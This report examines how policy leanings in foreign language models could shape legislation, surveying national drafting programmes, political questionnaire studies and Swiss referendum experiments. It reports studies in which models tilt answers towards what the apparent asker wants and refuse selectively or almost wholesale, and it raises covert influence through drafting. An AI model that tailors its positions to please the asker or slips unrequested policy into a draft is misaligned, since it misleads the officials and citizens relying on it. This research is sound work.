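# Detecting policy leanings in foreign language models used to draft law

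## Foreign models in law drafting, and what counts as a policy leaning

Governments and legislatures in a growing number of countries use large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT, to help draft, check and explain legislation. These models learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so most other states that want one for this work use a foreign model, meaning one whose developer is based in another country and subject to that country's laws.

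The officials who commission a bill rarely give instructions on every matter it settles, so whoever writes the text fills the gaps. When a drafter in a government law office does this, colleagues know the drafter's habits and can ask for reasons. A foreign model's tendencies come from training that the state neither ran nor observed. They may favour particular policies, and they may vary with the language of the request, the country concerned or the developer's home country.

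### How a bill is made, and where models enter

Lawmaking procedures differ between countries, but New Zealand's is a fair example of a parliamentary system. A ministry settles the policy, often after inviting public comment, and writes drafting instructions. The Parliamentary Counsel Office turns these into the clauses of a bill. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee (2023), in a briefing to the Attorney-General, listed the Crown Law Office and the Ministry of Justice among the other bodies that help maintain the quality of the text. The bill then goes to Parliament with an explanatory note describing in plainer words what each clause should achieve. Members debate it at a first reading and send it to a select committee. It comes back for a second reading, a committee stage in which the whole House sits, and a third reading, after which Royal assent makes it law. New Zealand Legislation's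 *About Bills* lists the stages in this order, and members can change the text at some of them.

Officials and legislatures now use models at several of these points, starting before drafting begins. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reported British government figures for Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. It grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in which three New Zealand ministries used three different language models for the same kind of work. Models also write first drafts and explanatory notes, and check bills for mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that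 found an error in a gambling tax bill. The error was costing the state about €2 million a month, and the prime minister has since urged parliament to adopt such checks. In committee, where volume is often the problem, the Italian Senate uses AI to cluster similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible filibusters.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2024 Inter-Parliamentary Union survey of 115 parliaments or chambers. Only 3% used AI to draft bills and manage amendments, while 27% planned to. About 29% used AI for at least one task, most often transcribing debates. These figures probably understate the use of AI, because they are two years old, exclude the ministries where most government bills begin, and miss what Bar-Siman-Tov calls shadow use, when members consult a chatbot privately. Schneier recounts in *AI-Generated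 Law* that a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on water meters in 2023 and did not tell colleagues before they voted for it.

How much a model can influence a law depends on the task it is used for. A model that writes the first draft may determine the rule itself. One that writes the explanatory note only describes a rule somebody else chose, although many legislators will read the note more closely than the clause. A tool that sorts consultation replies less visibly affects which complaints are presented to a minister as a theme and which are grouped under "other".

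### The main national programmes

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system that would connect all federal and local law with court rulings and public services, follow legislation abroad and suggest amendments. The system would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. A month later the cabinet's secretariat said in UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) that human legislators would approve and issue the results. The system is still in development, and the secretariat's head, Maryam Al Hammadi, said in November 2026 that the government hopes to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. It will identify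 gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

Nobody outside the project seems to know which model will write those drafts. The Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) reported that it was unclear which system would be used. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), which announces a white paper on the project, names the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company of the Emirati group G42, as partners but does not name a model.

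Albania has a narrower task and a known supplier. To join the European Union it must bring its law into line with the EU's, and Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in December 2023 that the government would use ChatGPT to speed this up. Staff from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, formed a joint team with AKSHI, the Albanian state's information-technology agency, after an agreement with Mira Murati, an executive of Albanian origin then at OpenAI. Kokalari and Yeung describe the arrangement in *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe* and criticise it for treating accession as a purely technical process. Scan TV's *Integrimi në BE po shpejtohet nga inteligjenca artificiale* explains that the software translates EU acts and helps officials with transposition, the rewriting of EU rules as national law. Rama argues that the work would otherwise need "an army of translators, drafters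 and law writers", as quoted in IE University's *The Brief #010 AI to draft legislation?*. The government says the tool is already in use. In *AI and Human Rights* (2025), the Albanian civil-society groups AHC and SCiDEV object that the project went ahead without a clear legal basis or a comprehensive risk assessment.

Other countries have taken smaller steps. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a programme called Ulysses that analyses and classifies legislative material. Stokel-Walker reports that in early 2026 the Chamber was rolling out an internal chatbot under the same name and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT, which are all American. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed GENAI4LEX-B, a project to summarise committee amendments and check bills against drafting standards. The British government built Humphrey, the suite that includes Consult, in-house. Stokel-Walker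 does not name the models used in GENAI4LEX-B or Humphrey.

New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office ran the most cautious of these projects and described it most fully. In 2025 it tested whether a model could write a usable first draft of an explanatory note for bills that amend existing Acts. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws* reports that ordinary software split up the documents and the model wrote only the summaries. The model did much better on single clauses than on whole bills, where its results were weak. Catalyst, the technology company that built the prototype, describes its choice of model in *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*. It compared models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The large ones answered better, but Catalyst feared that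 drafters would trust them too much. It chose an 8-billion-parameter model, trained it further on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation and ran it on servers inside the country. The work stopped at a prototype, and nobody measured whether the tool saved time.

Running a model domestically addresses the worry that a confidential draft might reach a foreign company or fall under foreign data laws. Some developers publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can run, inspect and alter. A ministry that installs such a model in its own data centre still gets whatever the developer trained into it, and 200 local examples add only a little to that training. Catalyst stresses that its prototype does not depend on any single AI provider, but does not say who developed the model it used. It lists data sovereignty among the prototype's aims, but not freedom from a foreign model's leanings,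 which is a separate goal.

### Choice points

Suppose a small state wants its first data protection law. The minister's office gives a foreign model a one-page brief and asks for a full draft. Under the brief, the law must protect residents' personal data, create a regulator and require organisations to report leaks. A choice point is a matter that a bill must settle but the drafting brief leaves open, and this brief leaves several of them.

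| Choice point | Some lawful options | If the bill is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the regulator | The minister, parliament, the head of state, an independent commission | General rules on public appointments apply, which often leave the choice to the government |
| Whether individuals may sue | A right to damages in court, or complaints to the regulator only | Judges decide whether a breach gives the victim a claim |
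| How fast an organisation must report a breach | A fixed number of hours, a longer period, or "without undue delay" | The duty to report has no clear deadline |
| Whether the state is exempt | No exemption, one for police and intelligence services, or a general one | The country's rules for reading statutes decide |

Each row is a substantive choice. A regulator who owes the job to the minister will hesitate to investigate the ministry. A right to sue moves money and power towards individuals and their lawyers. Yet a competent draft could take either option in each row, and a busy official who receives forty tidy pages may not notice the choices in them.

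Even a detailed brief leaves some choices open. If the minister's office adds "follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation" (GDPR), that instruction sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours where feasible and gives individuals a right to compensation. It does not settle who appoints the regulator, because the GDPR lets each country choose between parliament, government, head of state and an independent body. A tool used for transposition work like Albania's also faces choices, because an EU directive fixes a result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities.

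### What a policy leaning is, and what it is not

A policy leaning is a model's repeatable tendency to favour one lawful policy option over others when its instructions leave the choice open. The tendency must be repeatable because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same brief can produce a different draft on the next run. A single draft in which the minister appoints the regulator is weak evidence of a leaning, but the model has one if nearly every draft in a long series gives the minister that power.

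Under this definition, a model can have a leaning that nobody intended, including its developer. Schneier raises the real danger of deliberate influence, in which AI would let the people who direct it write their exact preferences into thousands of special cases, perhaps covertly. A leaning is not necessarily bad. Many people would welcome a model that tends to favour independent regulators, though they might still prefer that the legislature had made that choice knowingly.

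Four other things can look like a policy leaning in a finished draft. The first is a factual error. If the draft sends appeals to a court that the country does not have, anyone can confirm the mistake in the statute book, but the statute book cannot settle whether parliament should appoint the regulator. A factual error can also lead to a policy choice. For example, a model may give the appointment to the president because of a mistake about what the constitution requires. A reviewer can test this by correcting the fact in the brief and running the model again. If the new draft still gives the appointment to the president, the error was not the cause.

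Following an instruction is also different from having a policy leaning. If a model writes a 72-hour deadline because the brief called for EU rules, the preference belongs to whoever wrote the brief. Here too, evaluators can vary the request, this time by removing the instruction and checking whether the deadline stays.

Drafting conventions, such as numbering, where definitions go, and whether to use "must" or "shall", vary by country. A foreign convention in a draft may irritate a drafter without changing anyone's legal position. A wording choice can be treated as policy if the alternative would change somebody's rights, duties, powers or money. Changing "the regulator may investigate complaints" to "the regulator must investigate complaints" turns a power into a duty, so the choice between them counts as policy.

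Finally, a single refusal favours no option, because the model drafts nothing. Refusals are harder to classify when they are selective. If a model readily writes a clause binding the intelligence services but declines to write one exempting them, the pattern across the two replies is a leaning. Anyone testing for leanings therefore needs to count refusals for each option rather than discard them as failed runs.

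### How a leaning gets into a draft

A policy leaning can first enter a model through its training text. A model initially learns to predict how documents continue, so where a drafting brief leaves something unspecified, the model is likely to produce a clause like those most common in that text. Those clauses come disproportionately from countries that publish a great deal of law and legal commentary in widely used languages. *Approaching the integration of large language models in the parliamentary workspace* (von Lucke, 2025) reports concern about the "strong Anglocentrism" that results from the dominance of English in training collections. A small state's own statutes may be a few hundred documents among billions. European data protection rules, and writing about them, are so abundant that a model could easily reproduce them as if they were the standard form for any data protection law.

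Post-training takes place after a model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model answers and which requests it declines. Developers typically have people or other models rate sample answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. The raters follow the developer's guidelines and also use their own sense of what is sensible. If they reward drafts that look thorough and protective, the model may learn to add a right to sue that nobody requested. Studies have found that post-training can shift a model's answers to political questionnaires.

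A system prompt takes effect later, when the model is used. It is a set of standing instructions from the provider or the deploying body, often hidden from the user. If the prompt includes "the minister appoints all regulators", the choice has already been made and the model is only following an instruction, even if the official using it never learns why. An instruction to "follow international best practice" leaves the choice open but still pushes every draft in a direction, because the model has to select whose practice counts as best.

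The remaining route is through retrieved documents. Many systems first search a library for material relevant to the request and give it to the model to use in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This reduces invented citations, but the library's contents and the way the search ranks them also shape the draft. The Emirati plan includes links to research centres around the world so that the country can follow the best international policies, and material from those centres could tilt a draft even if the model itself had no leaning. In Albania the tilt is intended, since the library is EU law and the goal is a planned legal transplant, a rule or institution taken from one legal system into another.

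A state controls some of these routes much more than others. It can immediately choose its own library and write its own part of the system prompt. If the model's weights are open, it can also add some post-training, as New Zealand did. The developer controls the training text and most of the post-training.

### Why a leaning needs a reference

A ministry cannot get a neutral draft by demanding one, as the last column of the table shows. A bill with no clause on whether it binds the state still affects the state, in a way that depends on where the bill becomes law. In New Zealand an Act does not bind the Crown without express words, so omitting the clause exempts the government, though elsewhere the same omission may bind it. Leaving out the right to sue is also a policy choice, because it leaves the question to judges.

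A ministry would be wise to ask the model to list options instead of choosing one. But the model still determines which options appear, in what order, and how favorably each is described. Aiming for the middle option also fails, because which option is in the middle depends on what else is listed.

A leaning is therefore always relative to a reference. A 72-hour reporting deadline matches EU law but is strict compared with a neighbouring state's Act that sets no deadline. Different references answer different questions. Comparing the model's draft with the state's own recent statutes shows whether the model departs from national practice. Comparing it with drafts that the state's human drafters wrote from the same brief shows what changes when the model replaces them. A third option is a paired-prompt test, which changes one feature of a request, such as the country or language, and compares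 the model's outputs. This can reveal whether the model treats two countries differently, but it would not detect a model that favoured the same policy for every country.

No reference is neutral either, since past statutes carry the politics of past governments and human drafters have their own habits. The state that will live under the law should choose the reference, and a finding means little unless that reference is stated. The claim "this model favours independent regulators" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the model is being compared with. A ministry could check the claim that the model gives the appointment to an independent commission more often than the state's own statutes of the past ten years do.

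## Political questionnaires and value surveys given to models

The simplest way to look for a policy leaning is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with those of political parties or survey respondents. This is a form of value elicitation, which means inferring a model's preferences from its answers to questions, choices or tasks. Most such studies place chat models left of centre. That result is hard for a drafting office to interpret, because the answers also depend on how the question is worded and who seems to be asking.

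### How a questionnaire study works

Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent rates each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz converts the answers into a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Many chat models tend to give arguments for both sides instead of choosing, so researchers usually add an instruction to pick one option. They often put each statement in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones, and repeat the test because answers can change from run to run.

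In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) score answers from −2 (most left-wing) to +2 (most right-wing). When agreeing is the right-wing answer, as with the statement that the rich are too highly taxed, strong agreement scores +2, agreement +1, disagreement −1 and strong disagreement −2. They reverse the signs when agreeing is the left-wing answer. A model that disagrees with the tax statement in eight runs out of ten and strongly disagrees in the other two would average −1.2 on that item. A model's overall score is its mean across items, and the six models they tested in April 2026 scored between −1.23 and −0.42.

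A score like that needs a reference group. In voting advice questionnaires, the parties answer the same statements as the model, so researchers can calculate how far it agrees with each party. Opinion surveys record how real people divided over each question, so groups of respondents can also serve as references. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the average respondent in a group would have to move along the answer scale to turn the group's answers into the model's. Suppose a question has four ordered answers. Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5% across them, Republicans split 5, 15, 30 and 50%, and the model always picks the second answer. The distance is 0.75 steps for Democrats and 1.35 for Republicans, so the model is closer to Democrats on this question.

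### Chat models tend to answer left of centre

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, in the winter of 2023–24. Most of the tests put the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social one. The Nolan Test, however, classified most of the models as centrist.

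The Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, has questions closer to real policy. For the 2025 election, it asked users about 38 proposals, including military support for Ukraine and a minimum wage of €15. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) put all 38 to three models, five times each. The table gives each model's average agreement with the parties, in per cent.

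| Party | Position | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (smaller, distilled version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | Left | 80.7 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| BSW | Left | 65.1 | 67.5 | 56.8 |
| Greens | Centre-left | 79.6 | 84.8 | 73.6 |
| SPD | Centre-left | 75.3 | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| FDP | Centre-right | 40.6 | 43.5 | 51.9 |
| CDU/CSU | Centre-right | 47.5 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| AfD | Right | 26.9 | 25.4 | 32.2 |

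The small gaps in this table mean little. GPT-4o's agreement with the Left Party had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across the five runs, so its order of preference among the left-wing parties could easily change. The gap between the SPD and the CDU/CSU is much harder to attribute to chance. But DeepSeek V3 declined to take sides until the researchers told it to assume the role of a voter, and GPT-4o sometimes answered only after they asked it to behave like a human.

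In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on the Political Compass. They object that nobody has documented how it was developed or pretested, and that some of its statements are loaded or irrelevant, such as one about astrology. They added items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes in many countries, for a total of 89 statements. Each statement appeared in its original form, a rewording and a version with the opposite political meaning. They presented each version in ten ways, giving 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, producing 88,110 responses, nearly all in free text. A separate classifier marked each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

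The score is based on net agreement, which is the share of answers that agree with a set of statements minus the share that disagree. It equals net agreement with right-wing statements minus net agreement with left-wing statements, divided by two, and ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with left-wing statements 60% of the time and disagrees 20% has a net agreement of +0.4 with the left. If it agrees with right-wing statements 30% of the time and disagrees 50%, its net agreement with the right is −0.2, and its score is −0.3. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite scores zero, so a general tendency to agree doesn't affect the result.

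The chat models leaned left, but even the most slanted scored only about halfway to the extreme, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. No model was clearly on the right. GPT-3.5 showed a much stronger lean on the Political Compass items than on the World Values Survey items.

Newer models give similar results. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models available in late 2025, including GPT-5 and several from China, and 96.3% of placements were in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. In May 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven models. Six began in the left-progressive quarter, and the other, xAI's Grok 4.3, was slightly right of centre on economics. Törnberg and Schimmel used 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a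 US polling organisation. All six of their models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on a majority of the questions, and on 75–82% of the most partisan ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's size affects its political leaning. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports from Wahl-O-Mat statements that larger models sit closer to left-wing parties, while Faulborn and colleagues saw little effect of size among the open chat models they tested. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests caution about small models that score near the centre. It reordered the answer options, so a model that picks answers by position rather than content ends up there. The larger chat models mostly landed on the libertarian left, but a score near zero often meant that the model was not responding reliably to the statements. This matters for a ministry that prefers a small model it can run on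 its own servers, as New Zealand's drafters did, because a centrist score doesn't prove that the model is balanced.

### Where the lean comes from

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through post-training. If the base model is neutral and the finished chat model leans left, post-training is the likely cause. In all three families of open models that Faulborn and colleagues compared, the base versions were close to neutral and the chat versions leaned left.

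Base models are bad at answering questions. Rozado could not use 42% of their answers and called that part of the study inconclusive. In Faulborn and colleagues' data, one base version of Llama 2 looked strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond" and moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for an opinion. An average score near zero might therefore reflect noise more than political neutrality.

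Sakhawat and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring the probability that the base model assigned to each permitted answer instead of having it write one. They could do this for only two models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family. Post-training moved the larger model from −0.5 to −4.2 on the Political Compass's economic axis, but moved the smaller one only from −0.6 to −1.0. Both became less libertarian on the social axis. The economic result is consistent with the view that post-training pushes models left on economics, though two models from one developer are weak evidence. The social result conflicts with the idea that post-training produces the whole left-libertarian profile.

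*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that developers' aims in post-training overlap with left-wing values, so a left lean follows. "Inevitability" seems too strong, because Rozado moved models to chosen points on the political spectrum by training them further on modest amounts of political text. A developer that wanted a different position could probably get one.

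Unintended shifts may matter more to a ministry than deliberate ones. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that further training can change a model's score, and that politically rich text did not shift it differently from neutral text. A state that trains a model on its own statutes could therefore change the model's answers on political questions without meaning to, so it would need to run the questionnaire again after training.

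### Matching a model to a country

"Left" and "right" in the German or American sense may be of limited use to a ministry elsewhere. Some researchers instead use international surveys that put the same questions to people in many countries. Much as in the comparison with Democrats and Republicans, they compare the model's spread of answers to each question with each country's, then average the similarity over all the questions. The country with the highest average is the closest match.

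The best-known collection of such questions is GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. By default, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer from a particular country's perspective, it gave answers closer to that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

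That result is three years old, and the newer studies described above do not update it. Faulborn and colleagues used World Values Survey items only to place models on a left-right scale. Sakhawat and colleagues used quizzes based on Western political thought and warn that these may miss divisions that matter more elsewhere, such as that between secular and religious politics.

Even a current match between a model's answers and a country's survey responses would need careful interpretation, because some country always ranks first, however poor the fit. Surveys also record public opinion, which can differ greatly from the country's law, so a model whose answers resemble those of Swedes will not necessarily draft laws as a Swedish ministry would.

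### Forced answers and changed wording

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made the best-known case against these tests in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass and found that ten forced models to choose an option. When they tested ten models without forcing a choice, four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant failed to give one about a quarter of the time. They then read 100 of the invalid replies. The model refused outright in only six, argued one side in 22 and argued both sides in 63, so forcing a choice often hides the balanced reply a user would have received.

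Small changes in wording also altered the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position moved farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart, but stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

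Later work answers part of this criticism by showing that the lean is not just a product of multiple choice. Faulborn and colleagues asked questions in ten ways, nine of which let models write freely, and still found a left lean in most chat models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) replaced the quiz with role-play over several turns. Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), and no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. Grok was again the exception; its average was slightly conservative but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

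Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models ten versions of the opening instruction and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the wording. The model accounted for 90 to 98% of the variation, depending on the axis, and the wording for less than 2%.

Röttger and colleagues measured how far a single model's answers move, while Sakhawat and colleagues compared the size of those movements with the differences between models, so the two results need not conflict. If models are far apart, each one's answers can shift noticeably without changing the models' order. Sakhawat and colleagues also tested newer models, which may be steadier. Their result supports using a questionnaire to compare two candidate models, but gives much less support to relying on a single answer from one of them.

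### One score can hide several positions

Giving a model a single score assumes that its views are consistent. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) summarises earlier work by Ceron and colleagues (2024), who found that models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. They consider a model to have a political worldview only if its positions are consistent across policy areas and stable when the prompt changes.

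*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. The models often scored as moderate overall because their strong positions on different issues cancelled out. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Many voters are inconsistent in the same way. But a ministry using a model to draft a policing bill needs the model's answers on policing, and an average over all topics could mislead it.

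A model's answers can conflict even within a topic. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support and that government should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, and both are relevant to whether a welfare bill should cut benefits for people who turn down jobs.

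The tests also may not measure what their labels suggest. Sakhawat and colleagues checked whether three quizzes agree when models take them. The economic scores agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Political Compass's social axis had a correlation of only 0.03 with another quiz's measure of attitudes to authority, but 0.72 with that quiz's measure of cultural progressivism. A "libertarian" result on this axis may therefore mean that a model gives progressive answers about religion and sex. It is poor evidence that the model would limit a minister's powers or refuse the police an exemption from data protection law.

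### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that models adjust their answers to suit the person they appear to be talking to. They asked models 500 highly partisan Pew questions, then repeated them with one added sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat instead, it rose to 85–93%.

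Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the answer that Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary test partly measures a model's attempt to please the sort of person who runs such tests. The models may instead read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction about how to answer. They accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but not all of it.

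Bućan and colleagues wrote 12 political personas, from moderate to extreme, and used the system prompt to directly instruct seven models to adopt each one while answering 70 statements. The persona explained 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on an axis running from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% on each. A large effect was partly built in because the personas were chosen to cover the political range, but a model with firmly fixed positions would have changed its answers less.

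Sakhawat and colleagues had found that the choice of model mattered most. The results differ because Sakhawat and colleagues changed the wording but kept the instructions politically neutral, while Bućan and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the politics of the instructions. A model's default leaning can be fairly stable and still change when the instructions call for a different one.

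A model's default position also affects how far it appears to move. Törnberg and Schimmel found much larger shifts to the right than to the left. Bućan and colleagues saw a similar imbalance and point out that models which start on the left have further to move when a prompt pushes them right. The imbalance therefore need not mean that models comply more readily with conservatives.

### What a score tells a drafting office

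A questionnaire is an easy first check that can show whether one candidate model gives more left-wing answers than another when neither has political instructions. This comparison is most reliable on economic questions. The answers on individual topics can also help an office decide which clauses to examine first. For instance, if a model consistently favours more public spending, reviewers of a benefits bill might begin with the clauses on eligibility and funding.

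The office should run the questionnaire with the same system prompt that its drafters will use, because the model may score differently without it. It should also allow neutral answers and count them, since forcing a choice would hide how often each model chooses the neutral option. In Bućan and colleagues' tests without a persona, one Qwen model chose it 82% of the time and one Gemini model chose it 6% of the time.

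It is much more doubtful that the score predicts how a model behaves in its work. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models label the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' questionnaire positions did not significantly predict their errors. With only 26 models, the study could have missed a weak relationship, and labelling news is very different from drafting law. Barmettler likewise found that models' positions on a Swiss questionnaire did not predict how they voted on actual referendum proposals.

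Political choices can also be less explicit in drafting than in a quiz. A quiz gives the model a political statement to judge, while a brief for a data protection bill may never mention that the regulator's independence is in dispute. The Political Compass has no statement about who should appoint that regulator or how many hours a company should have to report a leak, so a model's score on it doesn't show how the model would settle either question.

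## How models vote on real bills and divide real budgets

A drafting office needs to know how a model responds to specific choices, such as whether to accept a particular bill or how much money each service should get. Researchers have tested this by giving models proposals that voters or legislators had already decided on, and by asking models to divide a national budget. The results only partly match the left-of-centre scores that models get on questionnaires.

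### The Swiss experiment

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year, and before each vote the government sends them a booklet explaining what is proposed. In June 2026, Barmettler used these booklets to check whether a model votes in line with its questionnaire answers. The questionnaire was the 75-question 2023 edition of Smartvote, an online tool that compares voters with candidates. Barmettler left out eight questions about budgets because their format was different, then compared 66 models' answers to the remaining 67 questions with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament.

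Smartvote allows four answers, scored as 0 for "no", 25 for "rather no", 75 for "rather yes" and 100 for "yes". Barmettler measured agreement between a model and a party as:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's score − member's score)² ÷ 100²)

The average covers all the shared questions and all the party's members. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to one question, and a party's three members answer "yes", "rather yes" and "no". The differences are 25, 0 and 75, their squares are 625, 0 and 5,625, and the average square is about 2,083. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.21, so agreement is 79. The formula gives cautious answers high agreement scores even when they conflict. If a model says "rather yes" to every question and a member says "rather no" to every question, their agreement is still 75.

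Barmettler then gave nine leading models 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The models saw each proposal in the four national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh) and at three lengths: a short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full booklet with the arguments for and against. Agreement here is the share of proposals on which a model's vote matched a party's official recommendation. The main results come from the short German version, and they cover eight models because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of those requests.

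### From the left to the centre

On Smartvote, all 66 models scored within a narrow range to the left of the average member of parliament. They were clearly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas, with no clear lean on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. Most models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

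The referendums produced a different pattern. Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with it. The correlation ranges from −1, if agreement falls with every step to the right, to +1, if it rises with every step. The eight models averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, and the correlation was higher on the referendums for every model.

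The party figures show where agreement peaks, which a correlation of +0.34 does not. On Smartvote, the models agreed with the Social Democrats four points more than with The Centre, a party in the middle of Swiss politics. On the referendums, they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats, and it was the closest match for five of the eight models. On both tests, Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals, a moderate party slightly to the left of The Centre.

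Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but become more cautious when a real bill has costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than others, so a model that starts rejecting proposals will agree with them less, even if it has not moved to the right. This explanation fits two of the models very well but is harder to apply to the other six, which voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals in German.

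The contrast between abstract and concrete questions is also weaker than it sounds, because Smartvote asks about particular policies, such as whether paid parental leave should go beyond the present 14 weeks for mothers and two for fathers (Smartvote's *Andreas Wiesmann*, a candidate's published profile). Barmettler's Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against. The two tests differed in their topics, the answer scale, the text the models read and the group they were compared with, since individual members answered Smartvote while party organisations issued the referendum recommendations. Any of these differences could have affected the result. Putting the same proposals to the models in both formats would separate the effect of format from the effect of topic.

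### Voting no by habit

xAI's Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals in German, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, on eight. Their politics do not explain this. Barmettler counted 23 proposals on which yes was the progressive answer and 17 on which it was the conservative one. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this change-aversion, which is a status quo preference, meaning a tendency to keep the present law whatever the proposed change.

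These models may simply tend to reject whatever statement they are shown. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to judge legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. In English, the yes-or-no questions produced 31% to 203% more negative judgements than the choice between labels. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts fit a tendency to reject the statement at least as well. GPT-4o rejected 1,265 of 3,394 English statements when it chose between labels and 2,145 when it answered yes or no. When Braun asked whether it *disagreed*, so that rejecting the statement meant answering "yes", it still rejected 1,918.

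Braun found no common pattern in German, the language of the main Swiss results. But Braun's Mistral model, which was smaller than Barmettler's, judged 163 of 755 German contract clauses void when asked to choose between "valid" and "void", and 522 void when asked whether each clause was valid. The question format alone might therefore account for many of Mistral's no votes.

The Swiss ballots cannot distinguish a preference for the status quo from a habit of rejecting every statement, because yes always meant change and no always meant keeping the law as it was. Barmettler could have separated the two explanations by also asking whether the present law should stay. A model with a status quo preference would answer yes, while a model that rejects every statement would answer no again. The difference matters to a ministry because a real status quo preference could lead a model to retain old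 provisions when it drafts a reform, while a habit tied to yes-or-no questions might not affect drafting at all.

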